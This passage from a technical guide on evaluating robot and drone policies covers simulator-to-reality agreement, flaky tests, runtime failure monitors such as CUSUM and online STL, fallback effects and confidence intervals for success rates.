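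For robustness, the simulator should also agree with the real machine about which disturbances do the most harm. *A Practical Recipe* scales each policy's results so that its least harmful disturbance scores 0 and its most harmful scores 1:

sensitivity = (best success rate − success rate under this disturbance) / (best success rate − worst success rate)

On the real arm, the scaled drop averaged 1.00 for unfamiliar objects, 0.68 for layout, 0.24 for instructions and 0.01 for vision. REALM gave the same order, with 1.00, 0.64, 0.47 and 0.00. In VLA-Arena, layout scored 1.00 and unfamiliar objects 0.30, so a developer who relied on it would probably have worked on the wrong weakness first. Scaling hides how large the drops are. A simulator in which the worst disturbance causes a 5-point drop can give the same scaled results as a real robot on which it causes a 50-point drop, so evaluators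 should compare the unscaled drops too. The real runs in *LIBERO-VPro* showed broadly the same trends as its simulations.

#### Comparing whole traces

Two flights can both succeed and still follow different paths. In *Crazyflow*, Schuck, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave a small Crazyflie drone and four simulated copies the same paths to follow. They measured the gap between real and simulated positions as a root-mean-square (RMS) distance, an average that gives large errors more weight.

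| Simulator | Circle in 9 seconds | Circle in 3.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Crazyflow | 18 mm | 60 mm |
| gym_pybullet_drones | 47 mm | 122 mm |
| Learning to Fly | 88 mm | 226 mm |
| CrazySim | 104 mm | crashed too often to measure |

CrazySim runs the drone's actual firmware but had the largest error on the slow circle, so using real control software doesn't guarantee realistic flight. An accurate simulator can also be fast, since Crazyflow can simulate about 900 million time steps per second in total across many drones on a consumer graphics card. Schuck and colleagues built Crazyflow and tuned it with extensive measurements of these drones, which gave it an advantage over the other three simulators, although they corrected the mass and inertia in all of them.

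The evaluator can compare these errors with the flight's clearance margin. If the margin is 0.2 m, an RMS error of 60 mm is encouraging, but the largest error must also stay below 0.2 m, and it may be several times the RMS. The comparison must also use the policy under test. In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026), some drones that completed a course of narrow gaps in simulation failed in physical tests. Their simulated and real states hardly differed after the first gap, but they still failed at the second or third.

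### Simulator artefacts and fitted policies

A failure in simulation may be caused by the simulator. Chambers and colleagues ran 11,160 simulated drone flights, and the 77 that failed led to 11 distinct failure cases. Three were errors in the program that judged the flights. The team tried six of the other eight on the real drone, and four recurred. The other two involved the geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted area. After reaching it, the simulated drone ignored a pilot's command that the real one obeyed. The software under test was conventional, but a learned policy tested in the same simulator would face the same geofence behavior.

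To find failures that a simulator misses, the crew has to fly cases that passed in simulation, preferably those with small margins, as well as repeating the simulated failures in the field.

A cheaper filter is to run each test in two simulators and trust only the results on which they agree. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) discusses this approach. It would probably catch a faulty geofence if only one simulator had the fault. It doesn't help if both simulators assume that motors respond immediately, and it can discard a real failure that only one of them models correctly.

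Training in the simulator can bring simulated results closer to reality or further away. *A Practical Recipe* reports that fine-tuning the policies on a small amount of REALM data raised the average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.88. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, simulated and real results for harmful disturbances matched less well than without fine-tuning, probably because the policies had overfitted to the simulated tasks. Developers can cause a similar problem without training in the simulator by repeatedly choosing the checkpoint with the best simulated score. Evaluators should keep some simulated scenes away from the developers, and the real drone must fly the same version of the policy that the evaluators tested.

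### Other agents that do not react

The drone tests described so far contain only fixed obstacles because the UAV testing competition that shaped them uses stationary boxes. A drone that passes these tests may still handle people or other aircraft badly.

A simulated pedestrian who follows a fixed path can cause false collisions, as recorded vehicles can in open-loop driving tests, but one who always steps aside can hide a dangerous approach. Running both versions shows how much the result depends on the pedestrian's assumed behavior. The field crew can then test the encounters where the results differ, using a soft dummy on a moving platform.

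### Flaky runs

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails under the same conditions. In 2022, *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* reported discarding flaky tests, which made up 1% to 5% of the total. Valle and colleagues cite a study by Amini and colleagues in which the share reached 74% in some driving set-ups.

The randomness can come from the decision component or from the simulator. Valle and colleagues studied one system of each kind. An elevator controller that searches for good assignments partly at random gave different results across runs in a deterministic simulator. For a wheeled robot in Gazebo, most of the variation came from the simulation, including rounding errors, the order in which the computer processed events, and message delays. To tell the two sources apart for the drone, the evaluator can feed the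 policy the same recorded observations twice with the same random seed. If the proposed actions are identical, the variation probably comes from the simulator or from timing.

Discarding flaky tests would remove some of the most informative ones. Khatiri and colleagues note that flakiness is common in borderline cases, where a slightly different path turns a pass into a failure. If the drone's clearance margin averages 0.05 m and typically varies by 0.1 m between runs, the drone will fail the test about three times in ten. The evaluator should keep such a test, repeat it, and report the failure rate and the spread of the margins.

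Flakiness also affects field checks of simulated failures. Suppose a failure occurs in 30% of simulated runs. Even if the simulator is perfectly accurate, about 70% of field flights will go without the failure, so one good flight doesn't show that the failure was an artefact of the simulator. Five good flights in a row would still happen 17% of the time, and ten would happen 3% of the time.

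## Monitoring the system after each action

A 60-second flight at ten actions per second contains 600 actions. The final margin measures the worst moment, but the trouble may have begun many actions earlier, when there was still time to respond. A monitor is a program that checks the system during the run. In a test, its log shows the evaluator where the flight started to go wrong. On a drone in service, its alarm can also make the drone replan or stop.

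### The procedure for one action

1. Record the time, the measured state and the action that the policy proposes.
2. Predict the state after the action, using a model of the machine.
3. Execute the action.
4. Measure the new state.
5. Compare the measurement with the prediction.
6. Update the margin.
7. Continue if all the checks pass. If they don't, replan from the current state or stop safely, for example by hovering or landing.

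The comparison in step 5 gives the residual:

residual(t+1) = measured state(t+1) − predicted state(t+1)

The model can be as simple as the last measured position plus the commanded velocity times 0.1 seconds. Such a crude model produces large residuals in sharp turns even when nothing is wrong, so the evaluator should set the alarm threshold from undisturbed flights that include turns. The evaluator should also handle timestamps carefully, because if a measurement arrives 0.05 seconds late, a drone flying at 2 m per second appears to be 0.1 m out of place.

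The monitor should run after every action, even if the policy outputs actions in chunks. With half-second chunks, checking only between chunks could delay an alarm by half a second.

### A gust that no single residual reveals

Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.06 m, which the drone's residuals in calm air almost never exceed. The side wind from the earlier example then pushes the drone towards the wall from 2.0 m away at about 0.4 m per second, and the policy doesn't correct the drift. Each residual is only about 0.04 m, because each prediction starts from the latest measured position, which already includes the earlier drift. No alarm sounds, even when the drone passes the 1.5 m limit.

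A running sum of the residuals solves this. Engineers call the method a cumulative sum control chart, or CUSUM:

sum(t+1) = max(0, sum(t) + residual(t+1) − slack)

Here a positive residual means a push towards the wall, the slack is 0.01 m, and the alarm sounds when the sum exceeds 0.10 m.

| Time (s) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual (m) | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Running sum (m) | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
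| Clearance (m) | 1.96 | 1.93 | 1.88 | 1.84 |

The alarm comes after 0.4 seconds, with 0.34 m of margin left. Measurement noise rarely triggers it, because a reading 0.02 m too close to the wall gives a residual of +0.02 m followed by one of −0.02 m, since the next prediction starts from the wrong position.

Because of the slack, the sum also misses small, steady drift. A weaker wind that pushes the drone 0.01 m per step never raises the sum, but it uses up the whole 0.5 m of margin in five seconds. A plain check on clearance would catch that drift, which is one reason to run several kinds of monitor together.

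### What each kind of monitor can detect

| Monitor | What it compares | Example for the drone | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual check | The measured state with the predicted one | A side wind pushes the drone off course | A sensor error that shifts both by the same amount |
| Safety invariant | Current values with a fixed rule | Clearance falls below 1.5 m | Danger that builds up before the rule is broken |
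| Online STL monitor | The trace so far with a timed requirement | The drone can no longer reach the pad in time | Anything the requirement leaves out |
| Plan-execution monitor | The situation with what the next action needs | The parcel has fallen off before the drone is due to release it | A near miss in the middle of an action |
| Learned failure predictor | The run so far with earlier runs | The drone keeps turning back and forth | Failures unlike those in its training data |

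#### Safety invariants

A safety invariant is a rule that must hold at every moment, such as "the robot never moves while its emergency stop is pressed". In *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues (2018) describe a tool that alters the messages between parts of a running robot, for instance by replacing a speed with an impossible value, and checks what happens. They used it on 17 industrial and academic systems over five years and analysed more than 150 of the bugs they found.

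About 69% of the bugs made a program crash or freeze, which a tester can detect without any safety rules. This share is high partly because some of the systems had no written rules, so the tool could detect only crashes and freezes in them. In one system with such rules, 64% of the bugs broke a rule without causing a crash or freeze. Some rules compare one value with a limit, while others relate several values over time, such as a rule that the fans may not stay off for more than 10 seconds while the motors run. Where rules were missing, the testers sometimes inferred them from the documentation. This exposed 19 bugs, most of which the developers fixed.

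#### Online STL monitors

The usual algorithms for computing an STL margin, including the one that Koll and colleagues adapted, need the complete trace. An online monitor works on the part recorded so far. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) says such a monitor should produce intermediate estimates, store little data and keep up with the system in real time. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) explains that the monitor can report "unknown" as well as pass or fail, and can give lower and upper bounds on the final margin.

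In flight A from the earlier example, 40 seconds after take-off, the smallest clearance so far gives a margin of 0.2 m. A collision would reduce it to −1.5 m, so the final margin of the clearance half lies between −1.5 and 0.2 m. The drone is still 6 m from the pad's centre. The final margin of the landing half can't be below −5.5 m, the best value so far, or above 0.5 m, the value at the exact centre. Because "and" joins the two halves, the monitor takes the smaller of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds, which gives a range from −5.5 to 0.2 m. The range includes zero, so the verdict is still unknown.

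On flight B, the clearance is 0.1 m too small at 30 seconds. The upper bound drops to −0.1 m, so the flight fails whatever the drone does later. Ending the simulation there would save time, but the recorded margin would be −0.1 m instead of the −0.3 m that the full flight reached.

Flight C, the late one, stays "unknown" until the deadline unless the monitor also uses the drone's top speed. If the drone is 26.5 m from the pad's centre with ten seconds left and can't fly faster than 2 m per second, the monitor can report the failure ten seconds early.

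#### Plan-execution monitors

Some plans consist of larger actions, such as "fly to the pad" and "release the parcel". Each has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and effects, which should hold afterwards. If the parcel falls off on the way, the clearance margin doesn't change, but the precondition for "release the parcel" no longer holds.

Lima, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Plan Execution with Unexpected Observations*, studied such checks with simulated teams of three delivery robots. Their baseline makes a new plan whenever an action reports failure, the next action's preconditions don't hold, or the robots break a time constraint. Their own method first looks for another workable order of the remaining actions and skips any that are no longer needed. For example, if a machine is already on when a robot arrives, the robots go straight to loading.

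On nine tasks with deadlines, each run ten times, the reordering method replanned 0.7 times per successful run and the baseline 2.9 times. However, the reordering method completed 91% of the runs, compared with 97% for the baseline. Lima and colleagues attribute the extra failures to the time spent computing possible orders. With 90 runs per method, the gap could be due to chance, but a slow monitor can make a robot miss a deadline.

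### Learned failure predictors

Engineers can't write a rule for every way a robot arm might fumble a grasp, so they may train a failure predictor instead. The predictor outputs a failure score at each step and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a threshold. Its input may be the camera images, the disagreement among several actions sampled from the policy, or the activity inside the policy's network.

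VLA-TuG, a failure detector described in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026), monitors the internal activity of a vision-language-action model and takes less than a millisecond per step. It learns from failed runs in which someone has marked when the robot first made an obvious mistake or stalled so badly that it needed help. It is trained mainly on data from before that moment, because later data would teach it to recognise runs that have already failed. On unfamiliar tasks, VLA-TuG improved a measure of early detection by up to 30% over the best earlier learned detector.

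#### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Many of these detectors set their threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that here uses a set of successful runs for calibration. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), for example, sets each task's threshold at the highest score reached in any of 19 successful runs. A new successful run under the same conditions is as likely as any of those 19 to have the highest score of the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a false alarm.

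This 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the team might have collected. With one particular set, the chance that the true rate exceeds 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. A larger calibration set reduces this risk.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes that a single threshold for the whole run is also conservative. If scores normally peak while the arm grasps an object, that peak sets the threshold for the entire run. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) uses a threshold that changes during the run.

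Neither version guarantees that the detector will catch failures, since a detector that never raises an alarm would satisfy both. VLA-TuG's calibration therefore accepts only thresholds that, with high confidence, meet both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum early-detection rate.

The other weakness is that conformal guarantees assume new runs resemble the calibration runs. This matters more for robustness tests, which change the conditions on purpose. When Podolinsky and colleagues tested unfamiliar tasks, VLA-TuG still met its false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of the experiments in which the calibration had found an acceptable threshold. Earlier detectors met theirs in at most 21%. An evaluator should therefore measure the false-alarm rate again under each disturbance.

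### Counting alarms and measuring warning time

Three numbers describe a monitor's performance:

- The detection rate is the share of failed runs in which it raised an alarm.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which it raised an alarm.
- The warning time is the time between the first alarm and the failure.

All three should refer to whole runs. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) counts a successful run as a false positive if the monitor fires at any time during it. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step would disturb 45% of good flights if each flight had 600 independent steps.

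Published warning times are hard to compare because each team measures them differently. Suppose a detector raises the alarm a fifth of the way through each of five failed runs and misses five other failures. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) averages only over the failures the detector caught, which would give 0.2. *ReAP* (2026) counts each miss as 1, the latest possible time, which would give 0.6. The first paper warns that a detector can get a low detection time without being useful if it flags very few runs or flags every run immediately.

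Teams also disagree on which alarms to count as correct. Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm only if it comes no later than the start of the failure, while the surgical-robot study counts only scores above the threshold at or after that point. The surgical study measures how fast its detector reacts to a failure and includes computing time in the delay. Some robots also fumble and then recover, so *FailureSpot* (2026) marks the time of recovery as well. If the evaluator looks only at the final result, an alarm during the fumble counts as false even though something had gone wrong.

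### When a drone hesitates

Khatiri and colleagues measured all three numbers for a simulated drone in a study of whether indecision is a sign of danger. A search program placed two boxes in the drone's path so that safe routes were hard to find. The full dataset contains more than 5,000 flights. Three of the researchers labelled 731 flights by hand and settled disagreements by majority vote. They labelled a flight uncertain if the drone moved erratically for part of it, and unsafe if the drone came within 1 m of an obstacle, or within 3 m on a path with a high risk of collision.

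Their monitor, Superialist, reads only the heading that the obstacle-avoidance software requests. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and then reproduce it. The network is trained on five-second stretches of headings from normal flight, so it reproduces unusual headings badly, and a large error suggests that the drone is hesitating.

| | More varied obstacles | Less varied obstacles |
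|---|---|---|
| Labelled flights | 189 | 542 |
| Unsafe flights that were also uncertain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 123 of 138 (89%) |
| Uncertain flights that were also unsafe | 16 of 32 (50%) | 123 of 166 (74%) |
| Unsafe flights with an alarm | 13 of 25 (52%) | 120 of 138 (87%) |
| Safe flights with an alarm | 17 of 164 (10%) | 42 of 404 (10%) |
| Average warning before the drone came within 1 m | 50 s | 42 s |

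Superialist detects hesitation well, raising alarms in 84% and 93% of the uncertain flights. It is worse at predicting danger because some drones flew into danger without hesitating, while others hesitated and then found a safe way through. Even a perfect detector of hesitation would have missed 9 of the 25 unsafe flights among the more varied obstacles.

The share of alarms that are justified depends on how often flights are unsafe. It was 74% with the less varied obstacles, where a quarter of the flights were unsafe. On an ordinary delivery route, perhaps 1 flight in 100 would be unsafe. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, 1,000 such flights would produce about 112 alarms, only about 9 of them justified.

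The long warning times also call for some caution. In one flight, the first alarm came about 90 seconds after take-off, and the drone then hovered and turned until it entered the unsafe area at around 300 seconds. Flights like this raise the average, and a delivery drone with a 60-second limit would never get such a warning. Khatiri and colleagues also measure warning time up to the moment the drone comes within 1 m, which is later than the moment it violates the 1.5 m limit.

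The same three people judged safety and certainty from the same plots, which may have made the two look more closely related than they are. The simulations had no wind or moving obstacles. The drone's heading is informative because it has one forward-facing camera and must turn to look around, so the method may not work on a drone with cameras on all sides.

### Why monitors miss failures

#### Hidden state

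Some faults don't show up in the state right after an action. Hutchison and colleagues classified 133 bugs by the messages needed to trigger them. For 38 of them, the effect appeared only after the robot had kept running normally following the faulty value, for example because bad values built up in a filter. The evaluator should therefore keep monitoring for some time after a disturbance ends.

Wear can stay hidden for much longer. Borth, Tiemann and Barbini (2026), in *Meets Expectations*, point out that a scratched camera lens may go unnoticed if the weather improves at the same time. They propose checking detections in hindsight. If a car's camera detects a pedestrian at 10 m, the program checks whether it also detected the pedestrian at 20 m, as it should have been able to in the prevailing conditions. This needs no outside record of who was on the road, but it doesn't help with pedestrians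 the camera never detects.

#### Delay

Superialist averages four overlapping windows, which together cover 12.5 seconds of flight. This prevents false alarms at planned turns but makes the monitor slow to react to a sudden change.

Even with a fast monitor, a drone needs room to react and stop. Suppose it flies towards a wall at 2 m per second, the running sum takes 0.4 seconds to cross its threshold and the computer needs another 0.1 seconds. The drone covers 1 m in those 0.5 seconds. If it then brakes at 2 m per second squared, it travels another 1 m before stopping. To stay 1.5 m from the wall, it must be at least 3.5 m away when the trouble starts.

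#### Shared sensors

If the monitor uses the same sensor as the policy, one error can cause an unsafe action and keep the monitor from detecting it. Suppose the drone is 1.55 m from a wall, but its camera always overestimates the distance by 0.05 m and measures 1.60 m. The policy moves the drone 0.06 m closer, and the monitor predicts a reading of 1.54 m. The true clearance is now 1.49 m, which violates the minimum, but the camera measures 1.54 m. The residual is therefore zero, and the clearance check passes.

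A separate distance sensor could reveal the error. In a test, the evaluator should give the monitor the onboard readings it would have in service, but check its alarms against the independently measured positions.

#### Fragile monitors

A monitor can itself fail under disturbance. Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested monitors for the artificial pancreas, a device that measures a patient's blood sugar and doses insulin automatically. They trained two kinds of neural network to recognise unsafe doses and then added small random errors to the sensor readings. They scored the networks by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hazards detected.

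In one of the two simulators, a network with a memory of past readings did slightly better on clean data than one without, with an F1 of 0.93 against 0.89. With the errors added, its score fell by 36.8%, compared with 9.1% for the simpler network. In the other simulator, the network with memory lost less from noise. The simpler network's score rose there as the noise increased, perhaps because the noise caused extra alarms, some of which happened to be right. Training the networks to respect written safety rules made their outputs more stable in almost all cases.

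Hand-written checks can fail too. Hutchison and colleagues tested a robot whose speed limiter checked whether the current speed was above the limit. When the speed reading became "not a number", the value computers use for an undefined result, the comparison was always false, and the robot kept accelerating. It is safer to check whether the speed is within the limit and stop the robot if that comparison is false.

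### Fallbacks change the system under test

An alarm often triggers a fallback, such as hovering, landing or handing control to a human pilot. The fallback must still be able to help when the alarm goes off. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by saving the complete state of a simulation at regular intervals and trying different responses from each saved point. It ran 128,340 of these continuations with two robot-arm policies.

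On LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 runs. By a cautious estimate, only 14 of these contained a saved point from which the policy had at least an even chance of success if it simply continued. Adding a recovery script, in which the arm pauses, releases anything it holds, backs away and returns control to the policy, raised that number to 34. In some other conditions, the same script made success less likely, so it needs testing as much as the policy does.

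#### How many false alarms are affordable

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculate when it pays to stop a run and start again. Expressed in seconds, their break-even false-alarm rate is

f = p × d × (time saved per detected failure) / ((1 − p) × (reset + new attempt − time the stopped run still needed))

where p is the share of runs that fail and d is the detection rate. The "new attempt" is the average time to finish the task from a fresh start, including any further failures and resets.

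Suppose 5 of 100 drone flights fail by running out of time at 60 seconds, successful flights take 50 seconds, and a reset takes 300 seconds. An ideal monitor that stops every failing flight at take-off saves 5 × 60 = 300 seconds per 100 flights. A false alarm halfway through a good flight adds a 300-second reset and a new attempt of about 69 seconds, minus the 25 seconds that the stopped flight still needed, or 344 seconds. The monitor therefore saves time overall only if it stops fewer than about 0.9% of good flights this way, which is less than one of the 95.

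For the robot arms, the break-even rate with an ideal detector was between 2.0% and 3.3%. One real monitor, tuned for false alarms in 5% of successful runs, raised the average overhead of a completed task by about 0.08 resets. The real monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons on the usual detection and timing measures, but none of the 15 that compared their overhead with that of never intervening.

These results depend on the consequences of a failure. Every failed run in the study ended in a timeout, so stopping early saved only time. If an alarm prevented a drone from hitting a person, many more false alarms would be acceptable.

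#### Results with and without the monitor

Adding a fallback to a drone changes the system being tested. The table shows a hypothetical test of 1,000 flights, each run with and without the fallback from the same starting state and under the same disturbances. The monitor raises an alarm in 87 of the 100 flights that would violate the clearance limit without the fallback, and in 90 of the 900 that would not. After an alarm, the drone lands at the nearest clear spot, in time to prevent 70 of the violations.

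| Outcome | Fallback off | Fallback on |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivered on time with enough clearance | 900 | 810 |
| Landed early with enough clearance | 0 | 160 |
| Clearance limit violated | 100 | 30 |

The fallback reduces violations from 10% to 3%, but deliveries that meet the whole requirement fall from 90% to 81%. Reporting only one of these changes would be misleading, because the monitor looks like a clear improvement judged by violations and harmful judged by deliveries. A developer comparing checkpoints needs the figures with the fallback off, which describe the policy itself. An operator who will fly with the fallback on needs the figures with it on.

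The evaluator also needs runs with the fallback off to measure the false-alarm rate, because once a drone has landed early, nobody can tell from that flight whether it would have reached the pad safely. In a simulator, the evaluator can repeat the flight under the same conditions with the fallback disabled. In the field, the crew can set the monitor to record alarms without triggering the fallback, while a safety pilot stands ready to take over.

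## Estimating robustness from repeated runs

In the hypothetical test of the fallback, the drone met its whole requirement in 900 of 1,000 flights with the fallback off. Another 1,000 flights under the same conditions would probably give a slightly different count, so 90% is an estimate. The evaluator needs to state which conditions the estimate applies to and how far off it could be.

### A probability and its interval

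Percassi, Castellanos-Paez and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Quantify Plans Robustness in Real-world Applications*, define plan robustness as a probability:

robustness = probability that the plan reaches its goal when the starting state is drawn from a stated distribution

The starting state includes constants such as the strength of air drag, so the distribution can cover changes in dynamics that last for the whole run. The same definition works for a policy if the probability also covers random events during the run, such as gusts and the policy's own random choices.

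The estimate assumes that every robustness from 0 to 100% is equally likely before the first run. After S successes in N runs, robustness follows a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and N − S + 1, which most spreadsheets can compute. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5% point to the 97.5% point of this distribution. If a drone succeeds in 95 of 100 flights, the interval is 88.8% to 97.8%.

Small samples give very wide intervals. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists intervals for ten trials using the Wilson interval, another common method. Five successes give 24% to 76%, and ten give 72% to 100%. So even a perfect score in ten trials is compatible with a policy that fails a quarter of the time.

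### When no run fails

If every run succeeds, Percassi and colleagues set the upper end of the interval to 100% and put the whole 5% risk of error at the lower end. The lower bound then has a simple formula:

lower bound = 0.05^(1 / (N + 1))

| Runs, all successful | Robustness supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | at least 76.2% |
| 30 | at least 90.8% |
| 100 | at least 97.1% |
| 300 | at least 99.0% |
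| 1,000 | at least 99.7% |
| 3,000 | at least 99.9% |

Demonstrating a success rate of 99.9% instead of 99.0% takes ten times as many runs. At 5 minutes per simulation, 3,000 runs would take one computer more than ten days. The textbook confidence interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate, is useless here because it has zero width when no run fails. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval or the exact Clopper–Pearson interval for success rates near 0% or 100%.

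Good systems often fail at least once in a long test. A drone with a true success rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 300 flights without a failure. A single failure in the 300 lowers the bound from 99.0% to 98.2%. The evaluator shouldn't then add flights until the bound looks acceptable, unless the original test plan included a rule for doing so.

### A slow plan and a fast plan

Percassi and colleagues illustrate their method with a simulated car on a straight road. The car starts at rest and must finish between 99 and 101 distance units away, with a speed of at most 0.1. Each plan is a fixed list of times at which the car accelerates or decelerates. The slow plan lasts 25 time units and the fast one 17, and both reach the goal if the model of the car is exactly right.

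They then varied the drag coefficient and the strength of the car's acceleration, choosing each at random within a given percentage of its nominal value. They ran each plan 1,000 times at each level of error.

| Largest error in drag and acceleration | Slow plan | Fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99–1.00 | 0.54–0.60 |
| 5% | 0.18–0.22 | 0.09–0.12 |
| 10% | 0.08–0.12 | 0.04–0.07 |

In this model, drag acts only above a certain speed. Percassi and colleagues explain that the slow plan stays below that speed, so errors in the drag coefficient hardly affect it. The fast plan reaches that speed, so those errors change where the car stops.

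The slow plan still fails in most runs when the error can reach 5%, because it remains vulnerable to errors in acceleration. Without drag, the distance the car covers is proportional to its acceleration, so a 1% error moves a stopping point of 100 by one unit, the most the goal allows. If the error can be anything up to 5%, only a fifth of the possible values lie within 1%, which gives a robustness of about 0.20. If it can be up to 10%, a tenth of them do, which gives about 0.10. Both figures match the measured intervals.

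The slow plan is almost perfectly robust if the car's acceleration is known to within 1%, but very fragile if it is known only to within 5%. Whether its extra robustness is worth eight more time units depends on how much a delay matters compared with a failure.

### How much tolerance the goal needs

Many of the car's failures may be near misses. Percassi and colleagues therefore measure each run's distance from the goal, which is zero if the run reaches the goal, and count the run as a success if it ends within a tolerance B. They search for the smallest B that gives a target robustness, such as 90%, by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. An evaluator with a fixed set of runs can sort the distances instead. With 100 runs and a 90% target, the 90th smallest distance is the estimate of B.

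They tested this on traffic signals along a busy road in Yorkshire. They made plans for ten weekdays and ran them on 90 scenarios from sensor data recorded at 8 a.m. on weekdays in January and February 2022. A plan succeeds if enough vehicles pass through each part of the road without too many leaving at the far end. Robustness varied considerably between plans for different days. The plans usually needed a tolerance of about 5% for the best estimate of robustness to reach 90%, and about 20% for the lower bound of the interval to reach 90%.

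The gap is large mainly because there are only 90 scenarios. The best estimate reaches 90% with 81 successes, so it uses the 81st smallest distance. The lower bound reaches 90% only with 87 successes, so the cautious figure depends on one of the four worst scenarios.

In Percassi and colleagues' other experiment, a two-armed Baxter robot bends a jointed object into a given shape. They created 1,000 starting poses by adding random errors, with a standard deviation of 15 degrees, to each of the object's ten angles. The best and cautious estimates of the tolerance were almost the same. They partly attribute this to the random distribution, but the larger sample probably matters more. With 1,000 runs, the cautious estimate requires about 920 successes, while the best estimate requires 900.

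They conclude that the Baxter plans tend to be robust. However, their chart of robustness without any tolerance goes up only to about 0.3, so the plans miss the exact goal in most runs. They also note that the distribution of errors doesn't represent any physical system. The experiment demonstrates the method but provides little evidence about how a real Baxter would perform.

A tolerance makes sense for the drone's landing but not for its clearance. If 95% of flights end within 0.8 m of the pad's centre, the operator can build a bigger pad.

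### Choosing the conditions and the number of runs

An interval accounts only for the uncertainty from random sampling. It assumes that the evaluator drew the conditions independently from the right distribution, as *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) explicitly requires. The 90 traffic scenarios come from three winter weeks, so running more simulations based on them would not show how the plans perform in summer traffic.

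*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that reporting a single success rate takes about 100 real runs per condition, which gives an uncertainty of at most 10 percentage points either way. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many runs. The paper also cites a robotics team at the Toyota Research Institute that uses 50 runs per task, policy and condition on hardware and 200 in simulation, which give uncertainties of about 14 and 7 points. The team chose these run counts by convention rather than deriving them from a required precision.

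The earlier wind example shows how to divide a budget of 300 flights. At the inland site, only 5% of flights encounter the strongest of the three wind bands, where the drone succeeds 60% of the time. If the evaluator draws winds from the site's distribution, about 15 flights fall in that band, and its estimated success rate is uncertain by about 25 percentage points. With 100 flights in each band, that uncertainty falls to about 10 points. The uncertainty in the overall average, weighted by how often each wind occurs, also falls slightly, from 2.3 points to 2.1.

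Extra runs help most on tasks whose results vary most. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of AI agents that control robots, ran 23 highly variable tasks on four layouts each and 19 steadier tasks on one. The overall score from these 111 runs varied less than the score from 126 runs, three for each of the 42 tasks.

#### The average and the worst condition

The lowest success rate in a table of conditions is usually lower than the true rate for that condition. Suppose a drone has a true success rate of 80% under each of 22 disturbances, and the evaluator flies it 50 times under each. The lowest of the 22 measured rates will typically be about 69% by chance. The evaluator should rerun the worst condition with new seeds and report the new result.

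An average can hide poor reliability in one condition if results in the others are good. To show that the drone is at least 99% reliable in each of three wind bands, testers need about 300 failure-free flights in each band, not 300 in total.

### Why one run per variant cannot measure repeatability

LIBERO-Plus runs each of its 10,030 variants once. A policy that scores 80% might always succeed on 80% of the variants and always fail on the rest, or it might succeed 80% of the time on every variant. A developer would look for a specific weakness in the first case and a source of randomness in the second, but the score doesn't distinguish them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their LIBERO-Plus results don't measure how stable the outcome is on each variant.

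A second run of each variant would distinguish the two policies. The first would repeat all its results, while the second would get a different result on about 32% of the variants (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested policies for putting a green ball into a basket with a real robot arm. In each of twelve pairs of tests, he ran the same trained model twice on the same ten arrangements of balls. The number of successes differed between the two runs by an average of 2.0 out of 10, and the result changed for 40 of the 120 arrangements. He would have expected 44 changes if the arrangement had made no difference. A success on one arrangement was therefore weak evidence that the policy would succeed there again.

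Overall scores can still be stable, because changes in both directions cancel out. *PINT* (2026) evaluated one model on LIBERO-Plus with three seeds and got totals of 79.5%, 79.5% and 79.4%. If every result were an independent draw, the totals would typically vary by about 0.4 points, so many variants probably gave the same result each time, though the totals don't show which ones.

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) explains that changing the seed on a fixed set of test cases measures randomness in the simulator and the policy, but not how much the score depends on the choice of cases. Results can also vary when the seed is fixed. *WorldToken* (2026) evaluated 50 policies three times each on the same 1,150 episodes with the same seeds, and a policy's highest and lowest success rates differed by a median of 1.39 points and by up to 4.09.

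For the drone, the evaluator could run every variant once to estimate the average, then pick 50 at random and run each ten times to see how repeatable the results are.

### Runs that are not independent

The formulas so far treat each run as new evidence. If the evaluator flies the drone 30 times through the same obstacle layout, the flights share whatever makes that layout easy or hard. Statisticians account for this with the design effect:

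effective number of runs = N / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

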